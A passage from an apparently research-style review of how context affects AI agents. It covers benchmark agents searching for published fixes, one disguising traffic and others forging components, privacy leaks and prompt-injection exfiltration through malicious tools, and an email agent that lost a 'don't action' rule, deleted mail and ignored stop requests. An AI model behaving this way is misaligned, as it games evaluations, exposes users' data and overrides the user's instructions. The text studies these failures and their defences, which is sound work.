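Blocking the network also cuts agents off from legitimate documentation. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bars web access in its tests but notes that some bug reports contain links and images that agents cannot open as a result. Cursor's harness also removed the project's earlier history, which programmers use to find when a bug first appeared.

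In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tried to separate these effects by testing three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without network access, and with and without an instruction to write an original solution.

| Model | Standard prompt, network on | Standard prompt, network off | Originality instruction, network on | Originality instruction, network off |
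|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

When agents had the originality instruction, turning off the network made little difference. The instruction also told them to work only from the repository and avoid outside information of any kind, so they may have already stopped reading online documentation. The result therefore doesn't show whether they needed it.

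Ludwig and colleagues' results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks, are a better check. Agents retrieved useful material from the project's online sources in only 6–11% of those runs. With the standard prompt, turning off the network lowered scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points, compared with 9 to 13 on the Multilingual test. Losing access to documentation could therefore explain a few points of the drops Cursor measured, but probably not most of them.

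Removing only the later history avoids this objection, because none of it existed at the cutoff. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed it for eight models on the Multilingual test. No model scored higher afterwards, and Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

The drops Cursor measured could also be too small, because its strict harness still let agents download software packages, and a newer version of a package may contain the fix. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes agents at the AI company Poolside that searched package sites and web archives for solutions after the company blocked GitHub.

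Other features of the audit affect how far its figures apply elsewhere. Cursor saved its copies of the test environments before the maintainers removed the later history, so agents using repaired copies should find fewer fixes in them. Those agents could still find fixes on the web, where Opus found most of its answers. Agents also tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor prompted them to keep working without stopping.

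Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, because its Composer model competes with Opus and the company promotes its own private coding test as an alternative to public ones. But Composer has the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the audit, and Jain says that its standard score there is not reliable. The auditing model is a bigger weakness, because Jain reports no comparison of its judgments with human ones. Ludwig and colleagues used a panel of three models for similar work, and the panel agreed with human reviewers on 82% of judgments about whether an agent had successfully used a shortcut.

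### Are newer models more likely to look?

Jain concludes that retrieving fixes is far more common with newer, more capable models. The evidence from other researchers is mixed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that later history in SWE-bench Pro raised scores by up to 6.9 points. Opus 4.6 gained the most, though it lost almost nothing in Cursor's tests. The leak grew when the prompt told models to inspect the history, so different prompts may explain the disagreement. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also cites the evaluation group METR's finding that Opus 4.6 tried to game the grading in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in another test.

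Newer Claude models do not continue the trend either. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs (5%).

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a very different result for Opus 4.8. He gave nine models 20 hard problems from Linux and two other large projects, after removing the later history and blocking the network. The agents could read the code and propose a fix but could not edit anything. Eight of the models still looked for the answer in places such as deleted versions of the code, the blocked network and the rest of the disk. The exception was Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was to check the installed packages while working on a build failure, which Gui regards as ordinary work.

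Gui suggests that recent Claude models no longer have this habit, but Cursor's audit found it in most runs of the same model, Opus 4.8. The two studies used different problems, prompts and harnesses, any of which could have changed the model's behavior, so a single "cheating" rate for Opus 4.8 would not be very informative.

### Cheating, or using what was there?

Looking up an existing fix is often good engineering. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing a security flaw in a program that had previously worked. The agent searched the project's history for the original fix and found it. The paper calls this a reasonable strategy that human developers would also use, and blames the test for supplying the answer. A user who wanted the flaw repaired would probably be pleased.

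The case for calling it cheating is stronger when an agent recognises that it is being tested. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the repository. It then searched for the fix in the repository, on the network and elsewhere on the disk.

The wording of the task helps to decide between these readings. In their standard prompt, Ludwig and colleagues told the agent to fix the issue but did not tell it to avoid existing solutions. With the network on, 61–90% of runs on the Multilingual test included an attempt to find or recall an existing solution. The originality instruction reduced this to 10–14%. Attempts to reach the project's online sources fell from 30–68% of runs to 0.2% or less.

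Most of these agents stopped looking online once they knew it was against the rules, which suggests that they had been using what was available. But the instruction also included a warning that any solution based on outside help would be discarded, so the agents may have responded to that threat. A one-sentence ban reduced the behaviour but did not end it in a version of Poolside's model that was especially prone to it.

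Some actions are hard to excuse under any wording. Dan and colleagues allowed agents to contact only the service that ran the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for outside software as traffic to that service. Other agents forged a component they needed but could not download.

Training may explain why agents search so persistently for existing fixes. Poolside became suspicious when its model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of reinforcement learning, to about 64%. The model had been finding the fixes in the repository history. Training that rewards only passing the tests reinforces looking up a fix as much as writing one. Gui thinks other models learned the habit the same way and kept it in environments where there was nothing to find. His experiment shows that the models have this habit, but it doesn't show how they acquired it.

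### Sealing the tests

Whether or not retrieval counts as cheating, it can change which system appears better. *Ouroboros* (2026) compared two coding harnesses on SWE-bench Pro. Their ranking reversed when the paper excluded every problem for which either harness had accessed the published fix.

Maintainers and evaluators have responded by closing both channels. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes tests with no network access and no history after the original bug report. SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues released in October 2026, also removes the later history and lets agents contact only the model. It grades each agent's changes on a clean copy of the project, which exposes forged components the agent left outside those changes. It also repairs or drops 480 of the original 731 problems.

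Sealing off the test environment can block legitimate work. Poolside found GitHub hard to block because other parts of the testing process needed it and agents had good reasons to read other projects' code there. Some tests also include tasks that require the web. Jain accepts that tests of how well an agent uses a real project's surroundings may need open access, as long as developers say what the score measures.

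A sealed harness also cannot remove fixes that a model has memorized. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the published fix for at least one SWE-bench Verified problem. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave two older Claude models only the text of the bug reports and asked which files needed changing. The models named every correct file for 63–65% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but only 8–19% of problems from other collections.

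With both channels closed, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The fixes were public before the model's release, so memory may account for some of that score. Testing agents on private code, or on bugs nobody has fixed yet, would largely avoid this issue.

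## How does material in the context reach people who should not see it?

An agent may have a good reason to hold information, such as a job interview in the user's calendar, but pass it to the wrong person. This differs from the case of a coding agent that finds the published fix, which the test was supposed to keep from it. Disclosure can happen without an attack, although an attacker can make it much worse.

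### When is a disclosure wrong?

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the most widely used account of when sharing information is appropriate. Under her theory, contextual integrity, information stays private as long as it flows in ways that fit the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five parts of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

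Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for dinner, and the agent's context includes the user's medical notes, which mention a peanut allergy and an antidepressant prescription.

| Information | Recipient | Purpose | Does the flow fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and phone number | Restaurant | To hold the table | Yes |
| Peanut allergy | Restaurant | To keep peanuts out of the meal | Yes, for most users |
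| Antidepressant prescription | Restaurant | None | No |
| Antidepressant prescription | A new doctor | Treatment, in confidence | Yes |

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. Its booking agent may share a name, a phone number and any allergies, but no other health conditions. A filter that blocked all medical information would therefore leave out the allergy, and one that let the notes through would include the prescription.

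Many tests use a simpler rule called data minimisation, which lets an agent use sensitive information only if the task requires it. An agent could break this rule with the prescription in several ways.

| Route | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The answer | The agent mentions the prescription in its message to the restaurant |
| Tool arguments | The agent pastes the notes into the "special requests" box of a booking form |
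| Written reasoning | The agent writes the prescription down while deciding what to share, and someone else can read the reasoning |
| Stored memory | The harness saves the prescription, and the agent mentions it months later in another task |
| Messages between agents | The agent sends the full notes to a sub-agent that only has to choose a restaurant |

An agent can disclose information from its context through its actions, even if it writes nothing. *PrivacyFlow* cites a test on live shopping sites in which agents overshared five times as often through clicks and navigation as through written text. For example, a booking agent that filters restaurants by a diet linked to an illness gives the website a clue about the user's health.

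### Knowing the rule and following it

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that recognise an improper disclosure also avoid making one. Its 493 cases drew on US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowdworkers. In one, an agent helps John email his manager after seeing in his calendar that he is having lunch with a recruiter. A GPT-4 agent had gathered the material from simulated apps, so each tested model only had to write the final message. The researchers also asked each model whether sharing the information would be acceptable.

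GPT-4 gave the right answer 98% of the time but leaked the information in 26% of its messages. Claude 3 Sonnet was right 99.8% of the time and leaked in 38%. An instruction to protect privacy lowered these leak rates by only one or two percentage points, and Llama-3-70B leaked slightly more often with it. The gap between the models' judgement and their actions is more informative than the leak rates themselves, which are a poor guide to ordinary email because the cases were deliberately difficult and the users' requests were vague about what to share.

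*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and the software site GitLab. In each of 246 tasks, the user supplied a chat, email or set of notes that contained the information the agent needed, along with sensitive details it didn't need. One user wanted to ask for family advice anonymously on Reddit, based on a chat with his wife. The agent pasted in the chat, including her name and employer.

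Without special instructions, GPT-4o mini leaked in 46% of tasks, GPT-4o in 36% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10%. Most leaks occurred when the models wrote long pieces of text. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

GPT-4o protected privacy 91.5% of the time when asked about it, but 63.8% when acting as an agent. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4 Turbo (76.8% and 74.8%), and Llama 3.3 did better when acting (81.7% and 88.2%). Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that asking models about privacy makes them look much more careful than they are, but the table behind this claim lists the agents' task success rates where their privacy scores should be. The figures given here are the correct scores.

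### Is written reasoning private?

An agent can keep a detail out of its answer but include it in its reasoning. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open reasoning models by giving them invented user profiles with 26 details each, then asking for one detail at a time during tasks such as booking a restaurant. The models were told to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning, but they almost never did. Between 19% and 78% of their reasoning texts contained at least one real detail.

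In one restaurant booking, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give the user's age, but then continued reasoning in its answer and stated that the user was 41. On average, 5.6% of outputs included some of the reasoning in the answer. In the rest, a private detail in the reasoning is disclosed only if someone else can read the reasoning, for instance in a log or because the provider displays it.

When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score of the answers rose by 9.9 points, but private details appeared in the reasoning 12.4 points more often. The models seemed to become more cautious in their answers by repeatedly discussing the data in their reasoning. Replacing the private details in the reasoning with placeholders before the model answered raised the privacy score by 3.1 points but lowered usefulness, measured as the share of appropriate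 details that the model shared, by 8.1 points.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same problem with newer models and other people's records. In 3% to 49% of replies, protected information appeared only in the reasoning. Turning on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that contained a leak from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies contained one when the reasoning was included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

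### How much do current agents disclose?

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 tasks across 11 apps, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and GPT-6 Astra includes a sensitive background check in its message to the hiring manager.

To decide what counted as a leak, a language model judged each item from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. An item stayed in the test only if all three viewpoints rejected the disclosure. Further checks confirmed that privacy rules prohibited the disclosure and that an agent could complete the task without it. The agents themselves did not see any of these rules. These are the results for eight of the 12 combinations:

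| Model and harness | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in the first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
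| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect, because the requests used wording that tends to draw out surplus detail, such as asking for a self-contained briefing, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked. That selection may also be unfair to GPT-6 Astra, because Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to leak on the same tasks. Still, all the agents completed nearly all the tasks, so the large differences in leakage are not due to some agents doing less work. Leakage also depended on the harness. Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

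The repeated runs suggest that leaks depend heavily on the task. If Opus 5 in Claude Code had the same 32.5% chance of leaking on every task in every run, the share of tasks with at least one leak in five runs would be

1 − 0.675⁵ = 86%

The actual figure was 46%, so the agent must have leaked repeatedly on some tasks and rarely or never on others. Run length had only a weak effect.

The type of information mattered more. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of the protected personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 29.4% of the social security numbers and 17.1% of the credit card details. The agents seem to protect information that looks sensitive in any setting, but overlook information that is inappropriate only for a particular recipient. This distinction is central to contextual integrity.

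### Should a developer ask for discretion or withhold the data?

Zharmagambetov and colleagues compared both approaches. In one version, the agent's instructions listed kinds of sensitive data and gave worked examples of leaving them out. In the other, a separate call to GPT-4o removed unnecessary details before the agent started. These are the results for a GPT-4o agent that saw both text and screenshots:

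| Protection | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.2% |
| Filtering the data first | 42.7% | 14.2% |
| Privacy instructions with examples | 41.5% | 8.5% |

Filtering prevented about 60% of the leaks, although the paper calls it ineffective, and the agent completed seven fewer tasks out of 246. The instructions prevented about three quarters of the leaks, and the agent completed ten fewer tasks. The worked examples may explain why these instructions helped much more than the general instruction in PrivacyLens.

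Nobody in these tasks was trying to obtain the data. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested what happens when someone is. Their AirGapAgent divides the work between two models:

1. The user states the task, such as booking a table.
2. The first model reads the task and the user's full profile, and selects the details that the task requires. It never sees a message from the restaurant.
3. The second model talks to the restaurant but receives only the selected details.
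4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the agent can ask the user for permission.

They compared this design with a single model that had the full profile and was told to share only what the task required. The other party either asked for private details directly or invented circumstances, such as an alien invasion, to justify the request.

| Model and data | Appropriate details shared, direct requests | Private details protected, direct requests | Private details protected, manipulative requests |
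|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, full profile | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, selected details | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4, full profile | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, selected details | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |

The instruction worked almost as well as withholding the data when requests were direct, but it failed more than half the time against manipulation. The model still had to decide whether sharing was appropriate, and the attacker could influence that decision. The second model in AirGapAgent could also be misled by an attacker's story, but it had little data to disclose.

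The table covers the easier cases in a multiple-choice format. On the full set, with open-ended questions, Gemini Ultra protected 84% of private details under manipulation when it had only the selected details, and 31% when it had the full profile. The first model also needs a precise task description. When the description gave only a broad area, such as health or scheduling, average protection against direct requests fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. A permitted detail can also reveal another detail, as when an email address contains the user's name.

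Leaving medical notes out of the context achieves little if the agent has a tool that can open them. *GapLeak* (2026) criticises data minimisation for this reason, because it restricts what an agent may use without changing what it can access. When a task seemed to require missing information, agents searched for it in sources they had no permission to use, and manipulated websites then induced them to disclose what they had found. Telling agents to use as little data as possible only partly reduced the disclosures and also lowered task success.

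### From surplus context to a security risk

Prompt injection lets an attacker steal information without deceiving the user or breaking into a computer. The attacker needs an agent with three things: private data, text from an untrusted source, and a way to send data out. The booking agent has the medical notes, reads the restaurant's messages and can reply to them. Removing any of the three would prevent the theft, but a booking agent has to read the restaurant's messages and reply, so the medical notes are the easiest to remove. Hiding risky tools can also block some ways to send data out, at least until the task requires those tools.

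An installed tool can both add untrusted text to an agent's context and send data out of it. Jia, Wang and colleagues (*ContextLeak*, August 2026) tested what a malicious tool could obtain from an agent after a user had unknowingly installed it. The tool could expose the user's request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools, which may hint at the user's job or interests.

| Agent's model | How often the agent chose the malicious tool |
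|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, against which the researchers developed the attack | 86–92% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 | 56–85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 22% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of information. When the Qwen agent chose the tool, it passed on the user's request almost word for word, along with most of the conversation history and about 65% of the tool names. The users were simulated. The Claude Code figure comes from a separate test of 100 cases, so it is not directly comparable with the others. All the figures apply only when the tool is already installed, and they do not measure how often users install such tools.

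Four existing detectors missed at least 97% of the malicious tools used in the attack. Two existing methods of training a model to resist prompt injection worked better, cutting how often it chose the tool that exposed users' requests from 43% to 8% and 10%. But the quality of the inputs it gave to ordinary tools also fell, from 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 and 2.57. Before this training, the model chose the correct ordinary tool only 18% of the time, so the results may not apply to more capable agents.

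### Defences that limit what the model sees

The surest way to protect the prescription is to give the agent no access to it. In AirGapAgent, minimising the context reduced the share of appropriate details the agent provided by less than 1 point for GPT-4 and about 10 points for Gemini Ultra. In AgentDAM, it reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed by about 3 points, which is not directly comparable with the AirGapAgent figures.

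A second defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so its designs restrict what an agent can do.

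For the restaurant, such a design could work like this:

1. One model reads only the user's request and plans the booking: ask for a table, read the reply, and record the time.
2. A second model, with no tools and no access to the medical notes, reads the restaurant's reply. It can return only a time or "no table".
3. Ordinary software checks the format of that result and puts it into the plan.

A malicious instruction in the reply could still cause the second model to return the wrong time, but it could not make the agent email the notes to anyone. The drawback is that the agent is less flexible. If the restaurant requires a deposit, the plan has no step for paying it, so the agent has to stop or ask the user. A test with only simple bookings would not reveal this limitation.

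The third defence lets the agent hold private data but tracks where each piece may go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes one such system. The model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and a separate layer of software checks each tool call against rules about where the data came from and how the agent may use it. Ordinary permissions are much coarser. If they allow the agent to send email, an injected instruction can still put private data into a normal-looking email. A rule based on origin could allow an email containing the user's phone number but block one containing text from the medical notes.

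Bagdasarian and colleagues argue that fixed rules like these become impractical as the number of settings grows. In the restaurant booking, a rule that blocks everything from the medical notes would also block the peanut allergy. The developer could write an exception for allergies, or the agent could ask the user before sharing them.

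## When does showing an agent less make it worse?

A booking agent that can't see any of the user's medical notes can't warn the restaurant about a peanut allergy recorded in them. Keyword filters have also hidden tools that agents needed, and pruning cut GPT-4.1's success rate on hard AppWorld tasks by more than half. Before removing anything from the context, an engineer has to weigh the harm of losing it against the harm of keeping it.

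### A rule for keeping or dropping

A simple model can illustrate the choice. Let p be the chance that the agent will need an item later, L the loss if the item is missing, and h the harm of carrying it in the context. The harness should keep the item when

p × L > h

Suppose a coding agent is writing an invoicing program, and an early search result shows that one supplier lists its prices in cents instead of dollars. The agent has a 2% chance of needing this fact. If it needs the fact and doesn't have it, its chance of success falls by 50 percentage points. Keeping the search result in context lowers its chance of success by 0.2 points, because the extra text is distracting. Dropping the result lowers it by an average of 0.02 × 50 = 1 point, which is five times as much, so the agent should keep it. Dropping it would make sense only if the chance of needing it were below 0.4%.

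The answer can change if the agent can get the item back. If r is the chance that it notices the gap and fetches the item, and c is the cost of the extra steps, the loss becomes

L′ = (1 − r) × L + c

If r is 0.9 and c is 1 point, L′ is 6 points and the expected loss is 0.12 points. This is less than the harm of carrying the result, so the harness should drop it. Coding agents are often in this position because they can reopen a file. In LOCA-bench, the harness cut the oldest text when a task outgrew the model's context window. Zeng and colleagues think this is largely why Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had smaller windows, called tools more often than the other models.

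Engineers can rarely measure these quantities for a single item, and the harms don't simply add up, since a few lookalike documents can mislead a language model more than many unrelated ones. But the framework still helps engineers identify which items are risky to drop: those that are harmful to lose and hard to recover. A user's standing instructions are often both. An agent can notice that it needs a missing file, but it may have no sign that it has lost the instruction "ask me first."

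### The instruction that vanished from an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source harness OpenClaw to look through her email. In her account, quoted by Willison, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It started deleting emails and ignored her messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

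The compaction explanation, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes to Yue, may be incomplete. Another user suggested that the agent might also have had instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were new.

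Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They gave the agent a similar instruction, compacted its context into a summary at 100,000 tokens, and sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%).

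Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in context. In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam. Restating the rule alongside such a summary gives the agent contradictory instructions, and it may follow the summary.

### Do summaries usually drop rules?

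Wang and colleagues also planted 15 different rules in histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that, on average, only 17% survived compaction. GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 7% to 98% of the rules, depending on the setting. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none, because the rule usually came at the start. More rules survived in shorter histories, with about 90% surviving at 10,000 tokens in one set of agent histories.

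Wang and colleagues made artificial histories for the chat tests by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first might have looked irrelevant by the end, even though it was worded to apply for the rest of the session. But even with the 126 rules that the researchers found in real software requests, no method kept more than 29%.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what agents do when a rule is lost from their context. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. Seven models never broke a rule while it was visible in their context, but they broke the rules in 30% of runs after the context was compacted into a summary once. In a closer check of 81 compacted runs, agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 runs where the summary had left it out and in none of the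 18 where the summary had kept it.

The model that wrote the summary affected the violation rate more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction also raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. A model may refuse to disclose a customer's social security number even without an instruction, but it can't follow a rule that purchases above $100 need approval unless that rule is in its context.

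Chen's summaries were unusually short, so the overall violation rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. When summaries were limited to 300 words, they kept 88% of the rules, and agents broke rules in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, they kept only 23%, and agents broke rules in 28% of runs.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied longer and more realistic work. The instructions in ProgramBench include three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or build its version from the original. Although the summarising prompt told the model to preserve constraints, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Part of this increase may reflect which models reached a tenth summary, because the GPT models summarised their context more often than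 Claude Opus 4.6 and dropped more rules. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8, and Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5.

Agents in these tests began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules does not explain why they cheated. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also scored about as well when the harness compacted their contexts at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. Salle and colleagues point out that the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can reread it. In terms of the model above, r is high for the unfinished program and close to zero for the rules, and the benchmark's score depends mostly on the program.

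Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 specific instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, a far larger share than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. They dropped only 6% of the instructions about which features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about features from the code it has already written, while a request to leave a file alone may exist only in the conversation.

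### Keeping rules out of the summary

The remedy is to store standing instructions separately and put them back in the context, word for word, after each compaction. When Chen's harness did this, violations fell to zero for all seven models. The rules took up only about 47 tokens, so keeping them in the context probably did little harm. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act.

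Chen supplied the rules, but a harness usually has to find them in a conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any lasting rules into a list, which captured 90–95% of them. They then asked a model to choose between an answer that followed the rule and one that broke it. With the summary alone, the model chose correctly about 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Adding the list raised that to 93–96%. Their published method only adds to the list, so a harness would need a way to remove a rule when the user withdraws it.

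Users can also put a rule somewhere that the harness does not summarise. Chen compared four places, using three models and five company policies.

| Where the rule appeared | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, which the harness preserved | 0 points |
| A tool response | 33 points |
| The agent's stored memory | 45 points |
| A message from the user | 50 points |

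Whether a stored rule survives compaction depends on whether the harness reloads it. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue's agent later wrote her rule into a memory file whose contents effectively survive compaction. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to put lasting rules in the instruction file in the project's main folder. Rules that load only when the agent opens certain files become part of the history, so compaction summarises them with the rest of it.

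The model may fail to follow a rule even when it is in the right file. Anthropic says Claude Code treats its instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and tells developers to use a hook (a program that runs before a tool call and can stop it) when an action must be blocked. If a hook had required Yue's approval for every deletion, the summary's omission would not have mattered.

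### One agent or several?

A harness can also limit what each model sees by dividing a task among sub-agents. In Claude Code, for example, a sub-agent can read many files in its own context and send the main agent only a short summary. Whatever the summary leaves out is missing from the main agent's context, as it would be after compaction.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that a system with this design, in which Claude Opus 4 directed several Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research test. This is a relative gain, for example from 40 points to 76. But Anthropic estimates that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from separate contexts and how much came from using nearly four times as many tokens.

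*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues against dividing work among agents. Its two principles are that agents should share context and that actions carry implicit decisions. In one example, two sub-agents build parts of a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Each part may be fine by itself, but neither sub-agent could see the other's choices, and the main agent has to combine the results.

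The two companies were describing different work. Research sub-agents mostly read, and facts from separate pages can usually appear side by side in a report. Programming sub-agents make parts that have to fit together, so each one needs many of the others' decisions in its context.

Later research supports the suspicion that extra computing accounted for some of the benefit of using multiple agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five multi-agent designs the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single agent did as well or better across three model families and two sets of questions that required combining several facts, unless it had become bad enough at using its context. Multiple agents may still help with open-ended research, which can require far more reading than these questions.

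*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models when dividing a task among agents improves accuracy. Dividing a task reduces the errors caused by a long context but adds errors when one agent hands off information to another, so it helps when the reduction is larger. Suppose a long context lowers a single agent's accuracy by 12 points, while shorter contexts would lower its sub-agents' accuracy by only 4. Dividing the task then improves accuracy if the handoffs lower it by less than 8 points. As models get better at using long contexts, dividing tasks helps less, but handoffs can still lose information.

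Cognition has since started using several agents itself. Yan (2026) says in *Multi-Agents* that his original objection still holds when agents write in parallel, but that it now works in practice to have several agents contribute ideas or checks while only one makes changes. According to ZenML's summary, Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs per proposed code change, 58% of them severe. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the bugs a single agent would have found by checking its own work.

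### Will better models make selection unnecessary?

If a model could ignore everything irrelevant, h would be close to zero and a harness could keep almost anything that fits in the context window. Even a small improvement can change the decision. If a better model lowered h in the invoicing example from 0.2 to 0.05 points, h would be less than the 0.12 points the agent would be expected to lose without the search result, so the harness should keep it even though the agent could probably fetch it again. Current models are moving in this direction, and score nearly perfectly on some tests of finding information in long inputs.

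*Context Engineering in 2026* describes tests on a production AI tutor in which keeping everything, with prompt caching, beat summarising in some cases. A tutor's conversations are probably short compared with a coding agent's hours-long runs, so the result may not apply to longer tasks. In the Microsoft expense study, keeping less worked better for forms whose older snapshots were out of date.

Salle and colleagues found that removing more context than usual could worsen even a recent model's performance. When the harness deleted older reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, fell from 0.59 to 0.43. It fell by the same amount when a smaller model wrote the summaries. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell little or not at all in either case, so a developer who tests a method on one model cannot assume that it will suit another. The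 size of the loss is uncertain because they tested only three papers, with two runs of each per setting.

The same experiments offer some evidence that newer models handle compaction better. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model tested and the one with the smallest window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with later compaction but 0.38 with the earliest. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with larger windows may have had more practice at continuing from them. If newer models do write better summaries, compaction should become less of a problem as models improve.

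Breunig is more sceptical about how much this will solve. When O'Reilly asked how he knew his handbook would not be obsolete within weeks, he answered that giving an AI clear, consistent instructions free of noise would always be difficult, however good the models became. He argues that people are intelligent too, and still struggle to convey instructions and ideas to one another.

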